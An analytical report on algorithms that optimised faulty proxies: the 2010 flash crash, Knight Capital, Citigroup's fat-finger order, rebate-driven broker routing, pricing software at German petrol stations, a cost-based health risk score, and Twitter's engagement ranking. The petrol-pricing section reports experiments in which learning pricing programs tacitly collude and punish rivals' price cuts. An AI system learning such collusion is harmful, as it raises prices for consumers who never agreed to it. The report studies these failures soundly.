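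The company used an execution algorithm that targeted 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no condition on price or time. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces an edited summary of the staff report, says that the company had handled an earlier sale by combining manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

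The order seems to have been unusual, although *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (Nautilus, 2015), an article in the AI Incident Database, calls it large but "basically unremarkable". According to the staff's figures, in the previous 12 months traders had carried out only two single-day sales of E-Minis that were at least as large, and one of those was the company's own. By 2:30 p.m. the standing bids for E-Minis had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so the order was about one and a half times as large as all of them combined.

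### Thirteen minutes down

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very often and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. The timeline below combines the staff's account with prices from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011 draft), a study of the trading records. Times are in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling, with the E-Mini at 1,127.75 |
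| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000 of them; the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 net; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | With the price at 1,056, the exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75, and the price soon begins to climb |
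| 2:51 | The algorithm completes the order |
| 3:06 | The E-Mini reaches 1,123.75, close to where it started |

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell an equivalent where it is expensive. As the E-Mini dropped, arbitrageurs bought it and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Many firms' trading programs then shut down automatically, as designed, because prices had moved sharply. Some firms stopped trading altogether, and there were few or no buyers for individual shares.

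Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders carried out more than 20,000 transactions at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes". Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and when they did not want to trade, they quoted prices so far from the market that they expected nobody to accept them. These quotes satisfied the rule without providing the liquidity it was meant to secure, which makes them a clearer example of specification gaming than anything the selling algorithm did.

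The exchanges cancelled trades priced more than 60 percent away from the earlier price, so a small investor whose shares sold at half their earlier price had to accept the loss. Many of the badly priced trades came from small investors, including some who had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. These investors had no connection with Waddell & Reed's order or the futures market.

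### Volume as a proxy for liquidity

The 9 percent target relied on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 80,000, the algorithm sells 7,200 in the following minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The fast traders end up holding about as many contracts as before, so their trading has absorbed almost none of the extra supply.

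*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this as a loop in which the initial selling raised volume and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. The loop's strength depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Let *k* be the volume that results from each contract the algorithm sells, including the sale itself and any resales within the same minute. The algorithm then sells 0.09*k* extra contracts in the next minute.

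If *k* is 5, selling one contract leads to the sale of another 0.45, then 0.2, and so on, adding about 0.8 of a contract in total. But if *k* is above about 11, each round is larger than the one before, and selling accelerates until the order is complete or something interrupts it. *k* stays low when a buyer who wants to keep the contract takes it quickly, but it can rise a long way when fast traders have nobody else to sell to. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. That ratio shows how little of the volume then reflected a willingness to buy and hold, though it is not *k* itself, since many of those contracts came from other sellers.

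The staff concluded that in volatile periods high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity". In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was partly extremal and partly causal, since the algorithm's own sales raised the trading volume it was following.

The order book would have given a better signal. Bids had fallen by more than half before the algorithm started, and just before the pause they were below 1 percent of their morning level. An algorithm that matched its sales to the standing bids would have slowed almost to a stop. However, traders could have manipulated that proxy by spoofing.

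### What the seller and the exchange replied

Waddell & Reed said that it had accounted for only 1 percent of the day's trading, or 75,000 of 5.7 million contracts. It added that the price had risen during its sale and that the gap between the best bid and the best offer had widened for less than a second. The percentage is roughly right, but it compares the order with a whole day's trading when the company needed buyers within 20 minutes. The day's total also includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. The company's defence relied on the same assumption as its algorithm, that volume measures how much a market can absorb.

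CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, raised more specific objections. The selling company made less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising, and other traders did not know how large its order was. CME Group had a reputation to protect and also claimed that its markets had "functioned properly" all day, but the staff's figures support its account of the timing. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, leaving about 40,000 to be sold during the recovery.

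The 5 percent figure is compatible with the feedback loop. The algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading dropped whenever volume was rising. If volume jumped from 40,000 contracts in one minute to 80,000 in the next, the algorithm would sell 3,600 contracts in the second minute, or 4.5 percent of that minute's volume.

The algorithm also appears, from the staff's numbers, to have fallen behind its target, which weakens the case for the loop. Fast traders traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so roughly 420,000 contracts changed hands in those four minutes. The algorithm's 9% target would have been about 38,000 contracts, more than it sold during the whole 13-minute fall. It probably sped up as volume rose, as the staff say, but by less than the rule alone implies.

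It also sold faster after the pause, when the price was climbing, than before it, at about 7,000 contracts a minute compared with 2,700. Fast selling was therefore not enough to push the price down when there were plenty of buyers, and the harm came from selling when there were too few.

Other figures support the staff's view that the sell order mattered. During the fall, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, and investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought. The subtraction is crude because some of those buyers came only after the price had dropped, but it shows that this one order was large enough to account for the excess of selling over buying.

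### Fast traders and broken arbitrage

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account on each side of every E-Mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and holdings, and classified sixteen as high-frequency traders. In their 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, because after several minutes of buying they started to sell and competed with other sellers for the remaining bids.

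*The Flash Crash*, the version by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues that the *Journal of Finance* accepted, is more cautious in emphasis. It reports that fast traders' holdings changed with prices during the crash as they had on the three previous days. Their net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of all short-term intermediaries combined never exceeded 6,000. Firms that keep to such limits cannot absorb an order for 75,000 contracts. The two versions are compatible, because behaviour that does no harm on an ordinary day can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce.

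This research is not fully independent of the official account, because the staff based part of their report on an early version of the research and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC. The final paper avoids causal claims about fast traders because prices and holdings affect each other.

The E-Mini and SPY track the same index, so arbitrage normally keeps their prices together. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present "suggestive evidence" that this arbitrage broke down. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices on different trading venues had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall. When the gap was widest, a trader could in principle have bought the E-Mini for over 1 percent less than the bid for SPY. Without arbitrageurs, the company could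 sell only to traders in the futures market, although there were buyers for the same index elsewhere.

If they are right, the breakdown explains why the price fell so far, but it does not rule out a fault in the algorithm, since a price condition could have stopped it from selling when the E-Mini became much cheaper than SPY. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that half of the seller's orders were limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. Such orders can go unfilled when the market falls below that price, which may be why the algorithm fell behind its target.

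### The spoofing case

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. The CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010 with a program that kept large sell orders in the book and moved them as the price changed, so that they rarely traded. He had allegedly kept nearly $200 million of these orders in the book for more than two hours that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

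Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that he helped cause the crash. His orders could have discouraged buyers during the afternoon, when bids were already thinning. But according to the CFTC's complaint, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without any such result. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports on a study by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who found that unsettled conditions and the size and execution of Waddell & Reed's trades were sufficient to explain the crash. That means the crash can be explained without spoofing, although spoofing may still have contributed to it.

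The 2010 investigators found no market manipulation, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Mother Jones. Kirilenko and colleagues were unlikely to find any either, because their data covered only completed trades and spoofers cancel most of their orders. After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and attributed the same conclusion to regulators. Its account is hard to reconcile with the staff report, in which the first of the day's two liquidity crises began in the E-Mini.

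Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The evidence is strongest for the combined effect of a very large, price-insensitive order and a market already short of buyers. It is weaker for the exact strength of the volume loop, and weakest for Sarao's contribution.

### A gap in the objective

The algorithm followed a fixed rule and did not search for strategies, so the crash is evidence of a gap in its objective, not of a program discovering an exploit.

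Whether the result counts as specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition depends on what the company wanted. It said it wanted to reduce its exposure quickly, and the algorithm did that. The algorithm missed the intended goal only if the company also wanted a reasonable price, which almost every seller does. The company never publicly admitted that anything had gone wrong.

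In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines that surpass human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws two lessons from the crash. The first is that competent professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following the instruction when the assumption fails. The second is that simple programs can produce unexpected effects when they interact. Both fit the staff's account, which he follows closely. The first does not depend on how strong the feedback was, which is disputed, because the algorithm would have ignored the price even if its own sales had not affected volume.

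Bostrom's reading would mislead only if readers treated the algorithm as a small version of a superintelligent machine. The algorithm could not plan, and a more intelligent trading program might have noticed that buyers were missing. The case supports his point about instructions and assumptions, but gives no evidence on whether greater intelligence would make such failures better or worse.

The company's funds were among those harmed. Yueshen estimates in the INSEAD article that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the value of the order. The upper figure looks high. If the algorithm had sold every contract at the day's low instead of the 2:32 price, it would have lost 71.75 index points, or about $3,590 a contract and $269 million in total. But it sold more than half of them as the price recovered. The estimate may therefore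 use a different benchmark, such as the price of SPY.

Even the lower figure is a large cost for a faster hedge. The funds' investors bore it, though they had no part in choosing the algorithm. But the lower figure was only about 0.13 percent of the company's portfolio, which CME Group put at $75 billion, and that may be why the company could describe the trade as normal.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

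Two other official investigations show how different faults can cause similar damage. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's router failed to carry out its instructions and sent millions of unwanted orders. The SEC's 2013 order traces the trouble to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, customers' orders set off Power Peg. It kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted filled shares.

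Knight had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That spread the fault, because those servers then also sent orders to the old function.

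Knight's trading moved the prices other people paid. According to the SEC, Knight made up more than 20 percent of trading in 75 stocks and contributed to price changes of more than 5 percent in them. A better objective would not have helped, because the router's purpose was clear and the code failed to carry it out. Testing, a working alarm and a limit on the firm's total position would have addressed the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

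The Citigroup case began on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so he created an order for $444 billion of shares. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the details in its final notice of May 2024.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader had received a pop-up list of 711 warnings, which he could dismiss without scrolling through it. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before he cancelled the order, and some national share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British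 banks, fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million.

| Event | Did the software follow its instruction? | Main fault | Cost to the firm or its clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes, although it lagged behind its target | Volume stood in for liquidity, with no condition on price | $98.6–229.8 million (estimate) |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Old code on one server | More than $460 million |
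| Citigroup, 2022 | Yes | A number in the wrong field | About $50 million |

Waddell & Reed's managers intended the instruction they gave the algorithm, but Citigroup's trader entered the wrong one by mistake. Both algorithms lacked information that could have revealed the problem. A program with even a rough estimate of a bank's usual order size would have rejected $444 billion. The FCA criticised Citigroup for having no hard block that would have stopped the whole order. Such a block requires only a numerical limit, without any understanding of the trader's purpose.

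The algorithm's slow schedule also limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion. In 2010 Waddell & Reed's algorithm finished in 20 minutes, which left little time to recognise the problem and step in.

### Pauses and price limits

Stop Logic, the safeguard that interrupted the E-Mini's fall, checks the next trade before it happens. If that trade would move the price more than six index points, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have dropped the price by 6.5 points, because bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left.

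The E-Mini's price stopped falling at the five-second pause and started to rise within seconds of the restart. The staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, which, with the timing, suggests that the pause helped. One event cannot prove this, since the very low price could also have attracted buyers. Bostrom cites the safeguard as a reason to install automatic protections in advance, because the fall was too quick for human supervisors to stop.

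When many market makers paused their trading programs at once, they removed bids while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A market-wide pause, by contrast, holds back sellers as well as buyers. Exchanges also had different rules, so the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share while other venues kept trading it. CME Group therefore asked regulators for uniform limits in all markets.

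Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a pilot scheme that required every US exchange to stop trading a share in the S&P 500 for five minutes if its price changed by 10 percent within five minutes. In September 2010 the SEC extended the scheme to a wider set of shares and some exchange-traded funds. An advisory committee to the SEC and the CFTC made recommendations in February 2011. The CFTC lists them under *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

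In 2013 exchanges began to replace the pilot with a system called limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 percent on either side during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 cannot be sold for less than $38. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band is designed to prevent sales at a penny after a price of $40, regardless of the selling program's instructions.

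Regulators also tightened the rules that halt the entire stock market. These were not triggered on 6 May 2010, because the lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which lost about 9 percent. Since 2013, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. has triggered a 15-minute halt. The index fell about 8.6 percent in the flash crash, so the newer rule would have stopped trading, though probably not until the last minute or two of the fall.

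Later events give mixed evidence on whether such rules calm a market. On 24 August 2015, SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held, and the pauses made these gaps harder to correct, because an arbitrageur cannot easily value a fund when trading in its holdings has stopped. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the 7 percent rule halted the US market on four days. On three of those days, the market closed lower than it was when the halt began. Those falls followed serious news, however, and a pause can't be expected to reverse a fall that investors think is justified.

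A limit can hasten the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders who fear being locked in may sell before the market reaches it. In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt at 5 percent and a closure for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading. The thresholds were so close that a market reopening after the first halt could fall only a little further before reaching the second. China's experience is therefore stronger evidence against closely spaced thresholds than against pauses in general.

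Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath made a more controlled comparison in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using Nasdaq order data from after the flash crash. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders reach a more accurate price. But after a pause, volatility was higher and the gap between bids and offers was wider, so trading was more costly for a time. Price bands thus reliably protect against absurd trades, but the case for using pauses to calm traders is much weaker.

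Yueshen suggests acting earlier, by watching for prices that drift apart between venues. He thinks this measure might have warned investors three to ten minutes before a crash like the one in 2010. He derived it from a past crash, so its value depends on how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary days.

None of these safeguards changes an execution algorithm's objective. When the E-Mini reopened after its five-second pause, Waddell & Reed's algorithm kept following the same rule, and its sale of the remaining 40,000 contracts did less harm only because buyers had returned.

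## Field data on deployed algorithms

Regulators investigate an algorithm after an alarmingly bad day. An algorithm can also cost people a little money on every transaction for years without any single loss large enough to prompt an investigation. Researchers look for these small losses in large sets of records from systems in everyday use. They usually cannot switch the system off to see what changes, so each study needs a fair comparison, such as two identical orders waiting on different exchanges.

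### Brokers and exchange rebates

Most small investors in the United States let their broker decide where to send an order. A limit order may wait in an exchange's order book until somebody accepts its price. Exchanges typically charge a "take fee" to the trader who accepts the waiting order and pay a rebate to the broker who placed it. The fees fund the rebates (Carrier Management, 2014), so the exchanges with the highest rebates also have the highest take fees.

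A high take fee is bad for a waiting order because, when two exchanges show the same price, other traders tend to go first to the one with the lower fee. Suppose a customer bids $20.00 for 1,000 shares. A low-fee exchange pays the broker $1 if the order fills, and a high-fee exchange pays $3. Half the time, many sellers arrive, take every bid on both exchanges and push the price down to $19.99. The other half, a few sellers take only the bids on the low-fee exchange, and the price then rises to $20.01.

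On the low-fee exchange the order always fills, and the customer's gains and losses of $10 cancel out. On the high-fee exchange it fills only when the price is about to fall, so the customer loses $5 on average. The broker collects an average of $1.50 per order there, compared with $1 on the low-fee exchange. With these rebates, the broker earns more on the high-fee exchange as long as more than a third of orders there fill.

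In *Can Brokers Have It All?*, Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016) examined the routing reports that ten well-known national brokers had to publish for the last quarter of 2012. Four of the ten appeared to choose where to send orders based on the payments they received. These brokers sold their customers' market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, to market makers. They sent limit orders only to market makers or to the exchanges with the highest rebates.

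Battalio and colleagues studied how such routing affects orders, using records from a major investment bank. The bank's routing program sometimes had orders for the same share waiting at the same price on several exchanges at once. These orders faced identical market conditions, so any difference in the outcome came from the exchange. They compared how often and how fast the orders filled, and whether the price then moved in the customer's favour. They measured this price movement with the realised spread. For a purchase, it is twice the amount by which the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, five minutes later, exceeds the price paid. If a customer buys at $20.00 and the midpoint five minutes later is $20.02, the realised spread is 4 cents.

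The low-fee exchange did better in nearly every comparison. The bank's program chose when to post orders on several exchanges, so the moments it chose may have been unusual. Battalio and colleagues therefore analysed a broad sample of US trades, and again found worse execution where fees and rebates were higher. The evidence for the direction of the effect is good, but the total cost is less certain. None of these orders is known to have come from customers of the four brokers, so the results do not show how much those customers lost.

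Markets Media objects that execution prices leave out much of the economics of a trade. Studies ignore rebates because brokers receive them, but brokers also absorb the take fees when their customers' orders trade immediately. If competition forces brokers to return the rebates through lower commissions, customers recover part of what they lose. How much depends on how competitive brokerage is, which comparisons between exchanges cannot measure. The World Federation of Exchanges' *The SEC's Transaction Fee Pilot* adds that most rebates go to trading firms that handle no customer orders. This limits how much of the market the conflict of interest affects, but it doesn't help customers whose brokers are affected.

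*Retail Limit Orders*, a newer study in the Review of Finance, finds that small investors' limit orders cost about 10 basis points less than comparable orders that trade at once, after allowing for the cost of orders that never fill. That is a saving of $10 on a $10,000 order. About 65 percent of the limit orders in shares of large and medium-sized companies filled, as did about 60 percent of those in small companies. Small investors are therefore not generally making a mistake when they use limit orders. But the study compares types of order, so it does not show whether more limit orders would have filled on another exchange.

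Large investors face a similar conflict when a broker runs its own private trading venue. Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2019) found that brokers who sent more of their clients' orders to venues they owned filled a smaller share of those orders, and that their clients paid more to trade. The study controlled for differences in stocks, orders and market conditions, but clients might still have given these brokers their hardest orders for reasons the data do not capture. Luck is a less likely explanation, because each broker's results stayed much the same over time.

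### Whose objective the router serves

The client in the flash crash could have fixed its instruction by adding a price condition, but a customer who sends a limit order to a rebate-seeking broker may have left out nothing important. She has stated how many shares she wants and the most she will pay, and the broker knows she wants the order to fill. Within those limits, the routing program also optimises for the broker's revenue.

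A more careful instruction would help the customer only if she named the exchange herself, which takes knowledge most small investors do not have. A better forecast of which exchange will fill the order would not help her, because the program could use it to find the highest expected rebate. The result will change only if someone changes what the broker earns or what the customer can see.

Customers' choices contribute to the problem. James Angel, Lawrence Harris and Chester Spatt, whose argument Battalio and colleagues set out to test, suggest that many investors choose a broker mainly by its commission because they cannot judge how well it executes orders. That would give brokers a reason to keep commissions low and make money in ways customers do not notice. One small customer cannot change how the broker earns its money, and so cannot use Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weakening the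 incentive.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software can serve its owner well while harming people who never agreed to its use. German petrol stations use programs that set prices to maximise profit, based on rivals' prices, costs, sales and market conditions. The cost to motorists affects this objective only through the risk that they will buy elsewhere.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the spread of pricing software affected competition among German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, which gave the researchers prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications indicated that the software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

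The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe four signs: how often the station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly its prices followed the cost of crude oil, and how strongly they followed the local weather. For each sign, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of their changes came in the summer of 2017.

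Every station has some week in which its behaviour changed most, even if nothing important happened, so this method will misclassify some stations. But the changes cluster in one summer, just as the software came on the market, which suggests that the method mostly detected something real.

Adopters might also have raised their margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) for other reasons. A station with a better manager, for example, might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software to estimate its effect, reasoning that a brand's headquarters helps its stations install new technology but does not respond to one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

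A margin can rise because the software predicts demand better or because competition has weakened. To separate these explanations, Assad and colleagues compared stations with and without nearby rivals in a 2021 draft. They found no statistically significant change in average margins at stations with no competitor in their postal area, and the highest prices at these stations fell slightly. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both adopted it, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, and prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which would add about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

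The estimates changed as the study developed. A 2020 version by Assad put the increase in areas where both stations adopted at 28 percent. Clark and Ershov's later summary gives almost 40 percent for areas with two or three stations that all adopted. The share of stations counted as adopters fell from about 30 percent in the 2021 draft to about 20 percent, partly because the signs used to identify adoption had changed. Throughout these revisions, there was little or no effect unless every station in an area adopted, so this finding deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

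The main weakness is that headquarters may have changed other things besides the software. If two brands decided in 2017 to stop undercutting each other and bought pricing programs at the same time, margins would also rise only in areas where both had stations. The data cannot fully rule this out. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

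### How pricing programs could learn not to compete

Assad and colleagues favour an explanation that comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs trained by Q-learning set prices against each other in a standard economic model of a market with few sellers. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the others punished it temporarily, and then all of them gradually returned to high prices. Trading programs that learn sustained high profits in a similar way in simulated securities markets.

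Matching a rival's price cut deters undercutting more effectively when the response is fast. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns €180 an hour until its rival matches the cut. After that, each earns €90 an hour. Over a 12-hour day, a station gains €150 by undercutting if its rival takes three hours to respond, but loses about €112 if the rival responds within five minutes. Undercutting is unprofitable if the rival responds in less than 80 minutes.

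Some pricing behaviour at German petrol stations fits this mechanism. Where both stations in a local market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the algorithms, possibly because the programs needed that long to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

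The experiment may not carry over to real markets, for several reasons. Programs in simulations can take a very long time to settle on a strategy, and real costs and customers may change before they do. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the sophistication of a program's design affects how far prices rise above the competitive level. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker argue that better forecasts can make collusion harder in some markets. For example, a station that can predict an unusually busy Friday has more to gain by undercutting its rival that day.

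High prices can also arise without any punishment. If two programs happen to test a higher price at the same time, each loses few customers and may underestimate how much its customers care about price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proposes that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies that produce near-monopoly prices without explicit threats. Under that definition, a regulator could not conclude that a program was competing just because it had no punishment rule.

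A difference in speed is another possible explanation. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes how a firm has little reason to start with a low price if it expects a faster rival to undercut every price it sets. The slower firm charges more than the competitive price, and the faster firm charges slightly less than the slower one. Both earn more at their customers' expense. This theory predicts higher margins in areas where only one of two stations has fast software, but the 2021 draft found no increase there.

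The two stations may also have used the same program, but the study could not observe which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. A supplier that receives data from competing stations could coordinate their prices, or its program might respond predictably to copies of itself. The evidence that margins rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programs learned to collude on their own.

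### Health costs in place of health needs

Outside finance, a US algorithm for allocating extra medical care is an unusually clear case of a faulty proxy. Health systems use such algorithms to find patients with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one that was typical of the industry. It scored each patient's risk by predicting the future cost of their care. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

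The cost of a patient's care leaves out illness that goes untreated. Two equally ill patients might each need $10,000 of care a year. If one gets all of it and the other gets only $6,000 worth because they have trouble reaching a doctor, an algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would still rank the second patient as less in need.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The scores were based on predicted costs, and unequal access to care had kept Black patients' costs down. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, so at least 288 of every 1,000 places would go to different people.

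Records of illness are also imperfect because they omit cases that doctors never see. If Black patients had less access to care, the records probably missed more of their illnesses, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. A more serious limit is that these percentages count places in a programme and do not show how much the extra help would have improved the health of the patients who missed out.

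### Engagement in place of what users want

Social media companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see, but people also stop to look at things that annoy them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the proxy worked. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Both sets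 were collected for the same person on the same day, so differences between users could not explain the results.

The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose.

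Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which reduces the risk that they picked favourable results afterwards. One hypothesis was that the algorithm's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. It failed because readers reported more of all four emotions, so the effect on them was mixed.

The strongest objection is that what people say they want is also only a proxy. A user may tell a survey that she dislikes angry tweets and still enjoy reading them. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. The ratings also came from paid survey participants who judged a few tweets each, so they are little evidence of how months of use affect anyone's politics.

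Milli and colleagues also made a third selection from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. A platform that selected tweets this way might therefore reduce one harm but increase another, which users would not report because most people do not object to agreement.

### Faulty proxies and ordinary profit-seeking

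The four main cases differ in who wanted the result that the algorithm produced:

| System | Objective | What it left out | Who bore the cost | Did the operator benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' order routing | Rebates (inferred) | Chance and timing of a fill | The broker's customers | Yes |
| Petrol pricing | Station profit | What motorists pay | Motorists | Yes |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Predicted cost | Untreated illness | Black patients with unmet needs | Not if it wanted to help the sickest |
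| Ranking tweets | Predicted engagement | Whether users valued a tweet | Users and the people they disagree with | Probably, through more time on the platform |

The stations wanted higher profits and the petrol software delivered them, so it did not game its specification. The harm to motorists was a side effect. The extra profit could have come from better pricing or from weaker competition, and a comparison with stations that had no rivals could separate the two. The prices don't show whether station owners knew which of these they were buying.

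Field data can reveal a faulty proxy if they include a separate measure of the intended goal. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on patients' health as well as their scores, so they could show that the two diverged. But the data alone do not establish the goal. A health system that mainly wanted to reduce its spending might deliberately look for expensive patients, and the same algorithm would then be doing what its owner intended. The proxy counts as faulty because the programme's stated purpose was to help patients with complex needs.

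Twitter's case is harder because its managers could have wanted satisfied users, advertising revenue or both. The same ranking would be a poor measure of satisfaction but possibly a good measure of revenue. Users' ratings can show a gap between engagement and what users value, but not whether the company would regard that gap as a fault. A live trial of the selection users prefer could provide some evidence. If it satisfied users more without reducing revenue, a company that cared about either goal would have reason to adopt it. If revenue fell, the company's decision whether to adopt it would show which goal mattered more to the company.

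Brokers have a duty to seek the best execution for their customers, so their intended goal is easier to establish. The routing reports show where the orders went but not why. A broker may have believed that high-rebate exchanges filled orders just as well, in which case it was using a poor measure of quality. Or it may have known that they did not and preferred the rebates. A broker's behavior after learning about the harm is better evidence of its motive than the original routing.

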